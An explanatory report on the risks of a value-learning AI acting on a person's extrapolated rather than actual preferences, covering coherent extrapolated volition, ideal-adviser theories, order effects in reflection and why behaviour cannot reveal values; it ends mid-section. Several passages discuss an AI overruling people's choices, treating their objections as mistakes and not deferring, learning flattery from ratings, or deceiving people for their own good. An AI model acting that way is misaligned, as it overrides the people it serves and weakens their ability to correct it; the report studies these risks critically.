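# Replacing a person's actual preferences with extrapolated ones in a value-learning AI: the risks

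## Actual preferences, extrapolated preferences and the argument in outline

Value learning is a way of building an artificial intelligence (AI) without writing down its goal. The designers give the system evidence about people, such as what they choose, say and object to, and the system infers what to aim at. Researchers turned to the idea because written goals tend to go wrong, since a small error can lead to bad behaviour once a capable system pursues the goal. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version, in which the system infers a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much people value it, and then acts to maximise the expected number. With a good utility function, such a system could do more for people than they manage for themselves, whereas one that only imitated people could at best match them.

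Narrower forms of value learning are already in use. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, starts from people's rankings of a model's answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that both methods rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods of fine-tuning language models treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

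A designer who adopts value learning has to decide which preferences the AI should look for. Actual preferences are what a person wants now, mistakes included, as shown by what they say, choose and object to. Extrapolated preferences are what the same person would want under stated better conditions, such as more knowledge, more time to think or more self-control. An extrapolation procedure is the rule for deriving these preferences from facts about the person; philosophers often call this idealisation. All the evidence comes from people as they are, so an AI that aims at extrapolated preferences always has to go beyond the evidence.

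### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrated the difference between actual and extrapolated preferences with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows it is in box B. Going by his request, Fred's actual preference is for box A. His extrapolated preference is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

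Yudkowsky gave several reasons why giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be happier with box B. He would look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named box A only because he guessed wrong. He would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons agree in Fred's case, which is why it feels easy, but each is a different test. A drug that made Fred content with an empty box would pass the happiness test, but he might have refused the drug had he understood it. Extrapolated preferences, as defined above, rest on the last test, which is what Fred would have chosen under other conditions.

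Knowing that Fred would choose box B does not settle what the helper should do. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred, opening the boxes so that he can look, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower and quietly moving the diamond. If the helper opens the boxes, Fred's actual preference changes and he asks for box B himself. If the helper hands over box B against his request, an extrapolated preference has replaced his actual one. The dangers discussed here come mainly from replacement. Informing people is safer, though not always harmless. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that checking whether people's preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects them from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they come to want.

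The extrapolation is also very short. Yudkowsky then asked what Fred would want an AI's code to look like if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. This Fred would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. Somebody therefore has to define the procedure, which Yudkowsky called a "dynamic". He added that the name guarantees nothing about the process, since one could also give it to a process that pictures a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

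An AI that acts on a person's extrapolated preferences is not necessarily doing what is best for them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished several targets that the word "values" tends to blur. A person's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences (those shown by behaviour) count as actual preferences. Informed preferences, which a person would have if rational and well informed, are one kind of extrapolated preference. Interests are what is objectively best for the person. Drawing on David Hume, Gabriel noted that someone could know every relevant fact, reason well about means and still want something harmful.

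### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Under CEV, the AI should act on the extrapolated wishes that humans have in common. The 2004 definition begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together.

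The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagined someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a simpler way after another week of thought. Being more the person one wishes to be covers desires that a person disowns. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky did not count the killing as part of what Fred would want. The condition about growing up together is included because people form their views in company, and a procedure that modelled each person alone in a padded cell would miss this.

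The rest of the definition limits what the AI may do with the results. The AI acts where the extrapolation converges and where people's wishes fit together. A strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something. Finally, the procedure itself must be one that people would want on reflection. He thought of CEV as a first procedure that could later rewrite or replace itself.

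A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets more demanding conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments as fast as the AI could, and know themselves perfectly. The restatement also restricts the proposal to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and it advises against using CEV for the first advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its forerunners, does not assume that extrapolating human flourishing leads to a single coherent end.

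Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and called them ad hoc.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Box B is at a short distance, since Fred would agree as soon as someone told him. Sparing Steve is at a medium distance, because Fred would need much argument and education before the conclusion became obvious. A wish at a long distance is incomprehensible to the present person. Yudkowsky imagined far-future selves who would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now could follow. He thought this was a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

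Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolation. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and whether he will depends on things nobody can compute, the extrapolation has several possible results.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, if Fred would not want a banana once he had it, but would complain indignantly if he did not get it, no action would satisfy him.

Of the three, distance most directly affects whether Fred can catch an error. He can check a claim about a diamond by opening a box, but he has no comparable way to check a claim about the wishes of a self he could not understand.

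### Why anyone extrapolates

The case for extrapolating begins with requests that would hurt the people who make them. Arbital's example is someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous, and who does not want to drink poison. In a milder version, from LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition, the refrigerator has no orange juice, and a friend brings lemonade because the person would have asked for it had they known. People often do this for one another and seldom think of it as replacing anyone's preferences.

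*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a person values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke. Drinking poisonous juice is a single mistake that the drinker would be glad to have avoided, but smoking may be a settled part of someone's life, so an AI that withheld cigarettes would overrule a preference the smoker expresses every day.

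A person's actual preferences can defeat their own aims for reasons other than false belief. Gabriel also lists addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting, which means giving far too much weight to whatever comes soonest. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and want less. An AI that learned from their behaviour would infer that they need little and would therefore do little for them.

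In a current example from language models, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that users say they value honesty but reward agreement more consistently than correction when they judge answers, so training on those judgments produces flattery. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments for this claim. They propose fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than extrapolation, and they warn that a system graded purely on good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. The evidence counts against taking raw ratings as the goal, but it gives much less support to any particular way of correcting them.

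The same reasoning applies to whole societies. Arbital considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, perhaps to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky used the example of racially segregated buses, which some people still remembered when he wrote, and asked which present practices would look as bad to later generations. An AI that permanently followed today's actual preferences would also preserve today's errors. Lock-in, where people can no longer change the choice of values they live under, is therefore a danger whether the AI follows actual or extrapolated preferences.

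### Two forms of partial replacement

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes preference learning as a balance between literal obedience and independent judgment. A designer who accepts that description may let extrapolated preferences decide some of what the AI does. This partial replacement can take two forms.

One is a weighted sum. Let a(x) be the utility that a person's actual preferences give to an outcome x, and e(x) the utility that the extrapolated preferences give to it. The AI then maximises

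V(x) = (1 − w) · a(x) + w · e(x)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the AI serves actual preferences alone, and at w = 1 only extrapolated ones.

Suppose Fred's actual utility is 1 for box A and 0 for box B, and his extrapolated utility is the reverse. The weighted sum is then 1 − w for box A and w for box B, so the AI gives him box A when w is below one half and box B when it is above. Because there is no outcome between the boxes, the weight determines only whether Fred gets the box he asked for and cannot produce a compromise.

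That point depends on a choice of scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves every preference it represents unchanged. But if the designer multiplies only the extrapolated utility by ten, the AI switches to box B once w passes 1/11, or about 0.09. Even a weight of one tenth, which sounds cautious, would then overrule Fred. The sum has a clear meaning only if both utilities share a scale, and someone has to supply that scale. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) face a similar difficulty in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* when they compare an AI's values with human ones. In their simplest model, they assume a shared scale on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best.

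In the other form, the AI replaces some preferences outright and leaves the others alone. It might act on the smoker's better-informed preference about cigarettes and on his actual preferences about food, money and company. This requires no weight, but the designer has to divide the person's wants into separate matters, and wants do not always divide cleanly. If the smoker takes his breaks with colleagues who smoke, his wish for a cigarette and his wish for their company are partly the same wish. An AI that replaced the first and kept the second would be acting on a combination of preferences he has never had.

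### The argument in five steps

This report reconstructs the argument against replacing actual preferences with extrapolated ones from the work of several authors, including Yudkowsky, who was defending extrapolation. The argument follows the order in which a designer would face the choices.

1. The result depends on the extrapolation procedure. More knowledge, more time and more self-control change a person in different ways, and they need not lead to the same wants. Yudkowsky allowed that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones, though he thought they might also converge.

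2. The AI has to estimate the result, and the person's behaviour cannot fully check the estimate. The better-informed person does not exist and never chooses anything. Even for actual preferences, Gabriel notes, many different reward functions fit the same observed behaviour.

3. Replacing only part of a person's preferences can produce an outcome that neither the actual nor the extrapolated person wants. Cross and colleagues prove a related result about imperfect copies of human values. If people regard no outcome as perfect, an error about a single outcome can be enough to make a sufficiently powerful AI bring about the worst one.

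4. The person's objection loses its force. An AI that aims at what people would want can read a protest as one more actual preference, possibly a mistaken one. Yudkowsky held that Fred's considered disagreement should stop a human helper, but he did not carry the rule over unchanged to a powerful machine. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even an AI uncertain about our preferences might not defer to us.

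5. Prior commitment without an undo makes any of these errors permanent. Prior commitment means agreeing to act on the result of a procedure before anyone knows what the result is. Arbital presents such early agreement as an advantage of CEV, since people who disagree about the answer may still accept a common method of finding it. Yudkowsky himself warned against a first procedure that had already taken "one-way steps".

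Errors can enter in choosing a procedure and in estimating its result. These two steps match a distinction in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) between deciding what an AI's target should be and finding out what people in fact want. The claim about partial replacement responds to the hope that a small amount of extrapolation carries only a small risk. How long an error lasts depends on whether the person can object to the result or reverse it. A designer could therefore accept the first three steps and still extrapolate, so long as Fred can refuse box B, or give it back and have box A after all.

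## Choosing how to extrapolate

In the example of the boxes, "if Fred knew more" refers to one fact, and Fred would do only one thing if he learned it. Most wants depend on many facts, on how the person weighs them, and on who the person talks to. A designer who wants an AI to act on extrapolated preferences therefore has to turn "if he knew more" into an exact procedure, and two careful designers could write different ones.

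### What the designer has to settle

A reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) sketches a simple design. The AI observes someone and builds a model that predicts their decisions. It separates the person's values from their beliefs in the model, replaces the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the AI concludes that they want water. The design handles mistakes of fact, provided that values and beliefs can be separated cleanly, but it leaves most of the procedure unspecified.

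The designer has to choose which facts to add. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes an easy case. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the harder case of someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to try it. This person may have no false beliefs about pineapple to correct, but an accurate impression of the taste would create a new want. Philosophers have set different standards. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination, and many others required full information.

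Some information changes people, so extrapolating with full information is less safe than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If the procedure includes the novel, her extrapolated self is an egoist who thinks she learned the truth from it. If the designer excludes the novel as brainwashing, the designer has already judged which values she should end up with.

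How much reflection to allow is just as open. Carlsmith gives the example of a designer who settles on ten copies of a person who think for a thousand years, and who take no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He asks why the designer shouldn't choose a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. Wherever the designer stops, a longer process might have caught a mistake. Arbital's version of CEV avoids picking a number by having people consider all the arguments. But unless they can take in every argument at once, which would make them very unlike people, they have to hear the arguments in some order.

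Designers must also choose whether the extrapolated people consider arguments alone or in a group. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) imagines people who have grown up further together, and other proposals imagine copies of one person who argue, trade and vote. Any such group needs decision rules, and a group that decides by simple majority may reach a different view from one that needs near-unanimity. Telling the group to use the best voting rule to pick its voting rule doesn't help, because someone must first decide which rule is best.

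Finally, the designer can choose between what Muehlhauser and Williamson call an "idealized" self, defined by traits such as unlimited speed of thought, and an "extrapolated" self, which is what the actual person would become through certain changes or experiences. Many different minds may fit a list of traits. Extrapolation starts from the actual person, but its result may depend on details that looked unimportant when the designer chose them.

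### Railton's ideal adviser

Moral philosophers were making these choices long before anyone proposed them for an AI, because they wanted to say what makes something good for a person. One answer is that something is good for a person if they would want it when better informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson trace this idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton. The simple version wrongly implies that looking up session times isn't good for someone who wants to see a film, because a fully informed version of that person would already know the times and have no desire to look them up.

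Railton's 1986 definition removes the flaw by making the informed self an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of fact or reasoning about means. The informed filmgoer has no use for the timetable but would want the uninformed one to check it. Sobel explains that Railton also wanted an account of people's good that would not seem alien to them. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream may never have wanted any, but they are connected to it through their own tastes.

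Personal CEV applies the same kind of extrapolation to one person. Muehlhauser and Williamson study it because learning what humanity would want might require learning, at least partly, what individuals would want. Personal CEV resembles Railton's theory but has a different purpose. Railton's theory uses an adviser to define what is good for a person, so it needs a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a method an AI could use to learn what is good for a person, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. An objection showing that the adviser is occasionally wrong could therefore refute the definition while leaving the method usable.

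### Comparing lives that nobody could combine

An adviser has to know what each available life would be like. In 1994 Sobel published several reasons to doubt that one mind could know this. One of his examples, which he recalls in the 2009 article, is a person's possible first kisses. Someone who has experienced one of them can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anybody. Whole lives raise the same difficulty if, as Sobel argued, people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave them unable to experience another without bias.

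Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But an adviser who suddenly remembers, say, forty years as a monk and forty as a gambler sees both lives from a standpoint that neither the monk nor the gambler had, and may misjudge both. The process might also drive the adviser mad. The designer could require that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps no adviser similar enough to the original person would.

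Sobel also objected that people's outlooks change over the years, so each person has many informed selves, one for each moment, and these may disagree. He added that an adviser used to a far richer life might conclude that the ordinary person it advises would be better off dead, much as people might think of themselves if an accident left them with severe mental damage.

Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and some of these versions vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the versions can settle their disagreements by bargaining. However, no member can compare their own life with all the others. The parliament might therefore fail as a definition of a person's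 good, but it could perhaps still give an AI a good enough estimate.

The parliament still leaves the designer with choices to make. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive them insane, selecting members at random might produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad", so somebody has to choose the members. They also concede that the worry about being better off dead probably still applies. One could answer that an adviser with enough power would rather raise its counterpart to its own level than recommend death, but this offers little reassurance to someone who wanted neither.

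Living a life may not always make a person a better judge of it. A heroin addict knows from experience how good heroin seems, but few people would want that knowledge to count as a reason for giving them heroin. This weakens Sobel's demand that the adviser experience everything. But it also means that the designer has to separate experiences that inform people from experiences that overpower their judgment, and a list of facts about the experiences isn't enough to do that.

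### Whether the adviser still speaks for the person

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that even if an adviser could hold all this knowledge, its judgements might have no authority over the person they concern. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what they care about. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) sets out one line of her argument. Full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and then add facts. But people also ask what kind of person to be, and their ideals may conflict with what currently moves them.

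A man might be moved mostly by comfort and status but admire people who live simply and wish he were one of them. An adviser constructed to have his current motivations but know more facts might tell him how to become comfortable and respected. He could reasonably object that this advice is based on the motivations he is trying to change.

Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. The adviser would therefore start with the wish to live simply as well as the taste for comfort. This seems right and is the best answer to this line of Rosati's argument, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the ideal. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not have it. Most people would give the wish priority. Carlsmith points out that both are desires, and asks why a desire about desires should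 take priority.

The adviser could also change so much that calling it the same person means little. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in complex patterns. It cannot explain their appeal to the present Carlsmith and says they are probably not conscious, but it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or has just become alien to him.

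Carlsmith does not think the galaxy-sized being must still be him for its views to count, since psychological continuity might be enough. But continuity is easy to achieve. Someone could enlarge the mind of a dog or an ant in the same way, and it would be strange to ask the intellect that grew from a dog whether to euthanise the dog. Yudkowsky's measure of distance gives a simpler reason for caution, since Carlsmith could not check the being's advice even if it were still him.

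People can also change a great deal without any enhancement. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul discusses Mrs. Black, who does not want life-prolonging treatment if she ever becomes unable to recognise her friends and family. She develops dementia and no longer recognises them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul argues that no higher-order preference settles the conflict, and that there is no fact about what Mrs. Black prefers beyond what she prefers at each time. If that is right, extrapolating from her earlier preferences and from her later ones may give different results that are both correct. The designer therefore has to choose which preferences to start from as well as how to extrapolate them.

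### Why a theory built on preferences should idealise them

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Sobel sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. People look at a watch to tell the time, and they can make this method more reliable by cleaning the mechanism. This improvement makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct and there would be no reason to fix it.

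Enoch criticised theories on which things are good for people because they desire them. He concluded that such theories have no good reason to replace actual desires with idealised ones, such as the desires people would have if they were better informed. If the reason is that informed desires better match what is really good for a person, then something other than desire already determined what was good. If the reason is only that the theory gives more plausible answers that way, the idealisation looks ad hoc. Enoch thought the natural choice for these theories was to use actual desires, but that this gives the wrong answers. He allowed an exception for theories that openly set out to revise how people think about value.

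Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing. He compares providing it to running a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might cleanse her palate, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. They do not need to know her favourite beforehand, or to believe in a best flavour apart from her tastes. They want her to react to the ice cream as it is, without the aftertaste of toothpaste. In the same way, someone who wants an option only because they misunderstand it does not, in a sense, want that option.

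This is a good reply, and work by Sobel and Dorsey supports it. Sobel notes that someone rigging a theory to confirm what they already believed would be unlikely to choose an idealised agent whose wants are so hard to know. Dorsey argued in a talk that caring about desires already commits a theory to idealising them, though not in the way most of its defenders suppose.

But the reply covers only part of what designers hope to do. It explains why Fred should know what is in the boxes and why someone might be glad to have tried pineapple, but not why an extrapolated person should have more self-control, kinder feelings or another century of debate. Similarly, of eight examples that philosophers might use to motivate idealisation, Carlsmith counts only Alfred's robot puppy as a straightforward mistake about how to get what one wants. In another example, Betty is passionate about a cause because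 she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and she would give it up if she knew this was why. Betty has no false belief about what the cause would achieve, so the designer needs a view about which motives should count to say that her extrapolated self drops it.

### The same arguments in a different order

Ice cream testers vary the order of the flavours because one taste can affect the next, and they can have tasters cleanse their palates in between. The effect of an argument is harder to remove, because it can change how a person judges the next one.

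Ruth has some money to give either to a clinic in her home town or to a hospital abroad that would treat more people. She will hear two arguments, each of which gives her a reason to be suspicious of the other. One is that distance makes no difference to how much a life matters, so her warm feelings towards people nearby are a bias she should discount. The other is that people learn to care through loyalty to particular people, so she should distrust clever reasoning for giving that loyalty up.

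Score her preference on a line, with positive numbers for the hospital and negative ones for the clinic. Whichever argument comes first moves her 2 points. The one that comes second moves her only 1 point the other way, because by then she is suspicious of it. Starting from s, she ends at

s + 2 − 1 = s + 1 if she hears about distance first,

s − 2 + 1 = s − 1 if she hears about loyalty first.

If Ruth starts undecided, at 0, she gives to the hospital after hearing the two arguments in one order and to the clinic after hearing them in the other, though she makes no error of fact either time. If she starts at 3, she ends at 4 or at 2 and gives to the hospital whatever the order. Order changes the outcome only when she starts within 1 point of the middle, and unfortunately these are the cases in which people most want reflection to help them.

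More time does not necessarily help. If Ruth hears both arguments again and is still suspicious of whichever came second, she ends at s + 2 or s − 2, so the two versions of her move further apart. Averaging the results of the two orders after one hearing gives (s + 1 + s − 1)/2 = s, which is where she started, so in this example averaging removes the effect of the arguments along with the effect of their order. A better procedure might have Ruth go back and question whatever first made her suspicious. The designer would then have to decide how often she does this and which suspicion she questions first.

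Ordinary lives contain a good deal of path dependence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. A different meeting would have led to different books and friends. Carlsmith suggests that careful reflection could be just as sensitive to its path, though he also takes seriously the possibility that different paths lead to similar conclusions. Nobody has run a person's reflection to its end, let alone in several orders, so the extent of path dependence in reflection is unknown.

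### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out one procedure as the right one, and finds problems with all of them.

If the designer looks for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, the most natural candidate is full information, which leaves the person with nothing more to learn about the world. But someone who wants two conflicting things for their own sake may still want both after learning every fact. Careful reflection also involves balancing general principles against intuitions about particular cases, and facts do not settle how much weight each should get. Scientists favour simple theories, perhaps because the truth is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth for values to match.

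The designer could instead ask the person which procedure to use. This respects their actual preferences, but people can be undecided about how to reflect, and their answer may depend on something as irrelevant as the weather. Some would choose a procedure that locks in their beliefs early and leaves them permanently deceived. If the designer treats the choice of procedure as beyond criticism, it is exempt from the correction that extrapolation applies to the person's other preferences.

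The remaining option is to use whatever procedure the person would choose after reflecting. But they would have to reflect by some procedure, and many different procedures would lead them to approve of the one they had used. For example, someone brainwashed into devoting their life to making paperclips could sincerely say that the brainwashing had shown them what matters.

Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has final authority, and he prefers to treat such selves as possible advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see how other people live, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary. When he lets the ghost make copies, change itself and build a civilisation, he still wishes it well but gradually loses confidence in its values. He also mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be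 like the villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self. The friend would lose that choice if an AI acted on the idealised self's verdict without asking him.

On a related view, people want to keep working out what they think, so their preference is whatever that process would eventually produce, not what they want right now. They should define the process themselves. It might look much like living a life, with time to learn and have new ideas. If other people join in, it becomes a whole society, and choosing how to reflect means choosing how that society should live.

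On this view, the reflection itself matters morally. A superintelligence might be unable to predict how a very long life would change someone without simulating it in detail, and the simulated person could matter as much as anyone else. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a similar concern about their parliament, whose simulated members might be people to whom the designers have responsibilities. If so, an AI could not treat reflection as a quick calculation to finish before it acts.

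One objection is that none of this departs from actual preferences. If people want to work out their values at their own pace, that is already one of their actual preferences, and an AI that serves those preferences would let them. The objection seems correct, and it makes the view easier to combine with caution about replacing actual preferences. The AI would protect the conditions in which people reflect and leave the conclusions to them. A circularity remains, because people need some idea of what they value before they can arrange a good process for reflecting on it. Advice from a capable AI could help with that, so long as it does not settle the answer.

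### Arbitrary or only uncertain

The designer's choice between defensible procedures matters only if they lead to different preferences. In that difficult case, it also matters whether one of the procedures is right.

Someone who believes in values that are independent of what anyone wants can treat the disagreement as ordinary uncertainty, because further work might show which procedure identifies those values more accurately. On the view that the procedure makes its result correct, there is no such test. If two equally defensible procedures disagree about what Ruth should do with her money, more computing power won't reveal which one found her true preference, so the result on that point is arbitrary.

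Reasonable ways of extrapolating can still agree on some things. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, and thinks that doing so would be a mistake for him even if those selves agree on little else. Both versions of Ruth give her money to treat the sick. Where every reasonable procedure agrees, an AI can learn something about a person that does not depend on the designer's choice of procedure, and that an AI limited to actual preferences would not know.

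Where procedures disagree, no answer is wrong, but people who already lean towards one answer can still lose something by deferring to a procedure. If Ruth starts half a point in favour of the clinic, the procedure that begins with distance takes her to half a point in favour of the hospital. She would lose something she already cared about because somebody else picked the order of the considerations.

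The first step of the argument therefore holds only where reasonable procedures disagree. There, the extrapolated preferences depend on which procedure the designer picks, so the designer is choosing for the person, even if the designer thinks of it as a technical setting. An AI could act on what the procedures agree on, tell Ruth about both arguments and leave the choice between the clinic and the hospital to her.

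## Estimating what a person would want

Even if Fred and the designer agree on an extrapolation procedure, someone still has to work out what it gives for Fred. The simple design described earlier depends on separating a person's values from their mistakes. This is hard because the AI observes only the person's behavior, which is affected by both.

### The same choices with the opposite goal

Nora can have cake or fruit after lunch, and she has cake every day. She would make the same choices whether she preferred cake and chose what she preferred, which is the obvious explanation, or preferred fruit and always chose what she liked less.

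*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), the action the person takes in each situation, and has to infer p and R from it. Several different pairs of p and R are consistent with Nora's lunches.

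| Value of cake | Value of fruit | How Nora chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest value | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest value | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the values are | Cake |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Takes the best option unless she can see something sweet | Cake |

A friend of Nora's might believe the last explanation. If the friend is right, her extrapolated self, with more self-control, eats fruit.

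Watching Nora for longer would not show the AI what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows her policy perfectly, so it can already predict every lunch she will choose. They prove that, for any reward function, some planner would still produce her behaviour. For example, if a planner and reward function fit her behaviour, another pair that fits can be made by reversing the sign of every reward and adding a step to the planner that reverses the signs back. Changing the menu would not help the AI choose between the two pairs, because they have opposite goals but give the same behaviour in every situation.

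Nora may say she wishes she ate more fruit. Most people would count this as good evidence of what she wants, but the remark is also behavior that needs interpretation. She might mean it, or she might just be agreeing with a health-conscious friend. An AI can use the remark only if it assumes something about when people report their values truthfully.

The possible losses are large. If values range from −1 to 1, Nora loses 2 points in the worst case, when she gets something worth −1 and could have had something worth 1. An AI that knew nothing about her values could toss a coin, which in that case would give her 0 on average, a loss of 1 point, or half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that such an AI cannot guarantee a smaller loss, because for any policy it follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the maximum.

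### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An AI could do the same and reject the idea that Nora always picks what she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach, measuring how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Reversing both the goal and the decision rule in an explanation of someone's behavior hardly lengthens the program that expresses it. "Take the highest value" and "take the lowest value" are about equally short, and even in more realistic accounts of a person, the reversed version needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish someone's goal from its opposite.

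The shortest explanations of Nora's behavior are also useless for correcting her mistakes. Once an AI has a description of everything she does, it can add a few symbols saying that she values doing exactly those things, or that she values nothing and does them anyway. A complete version of her friend's account would be longer, because it would have to specify how tempting she finds each kind of cake and how often she resists. An AI that looked for the shortest program would therefore tend to conclude either that Nora never makes mistakes or that everything she does is a mistake.

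This result has limits. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the friend's account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also only conjecture, with supporting examples, that believable accounts of people are long. In one example, people changed what they would pay for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and mistakes would have to include how strong such effects are for that person.

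People judge one another's mistakes every day, however, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI with suitable assumptions could learn the rest from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set would be enough, and they mention an approach that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

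Poor assumptions about how people choose can lead the AI to misjudge what they want. A common assumption is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Nora chooses cake over fruit at lunch on four days out of five, the AI calculates that cake is worth more to her than fruit by ln 4, or about 1.4. It gets the same number even if she regrets every slice, and observing more lunches in the same proportion makes it more confident in that number.

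In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of assumptions designers might add. Some are obvious, such as that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. With others, the AI would rank moral values above tastes, or remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. Those are decisions about how to extrapolate, so a designer estimating the result has to revisit choices that were supposedly settled.

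An AI that serves actual preferences depends less on these assumptions. It can bring Nora cake because she asked for it, without deciding whether asking was a mistake. It does need the assumptions when it acts on something she hasn't made a choice about. But an AI that extrapolates also uses them to overrule choices she has made. If it has misclassified one of her values as a mistake, it will correct that value.

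### Learning people's weaknesses

An AI that had separated Nora's values from her mistakes would have a detailed description of how to make her choose badly. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this knowledge is more dangerous than knowing what she values, and illustrate this with a simulated video recommender.

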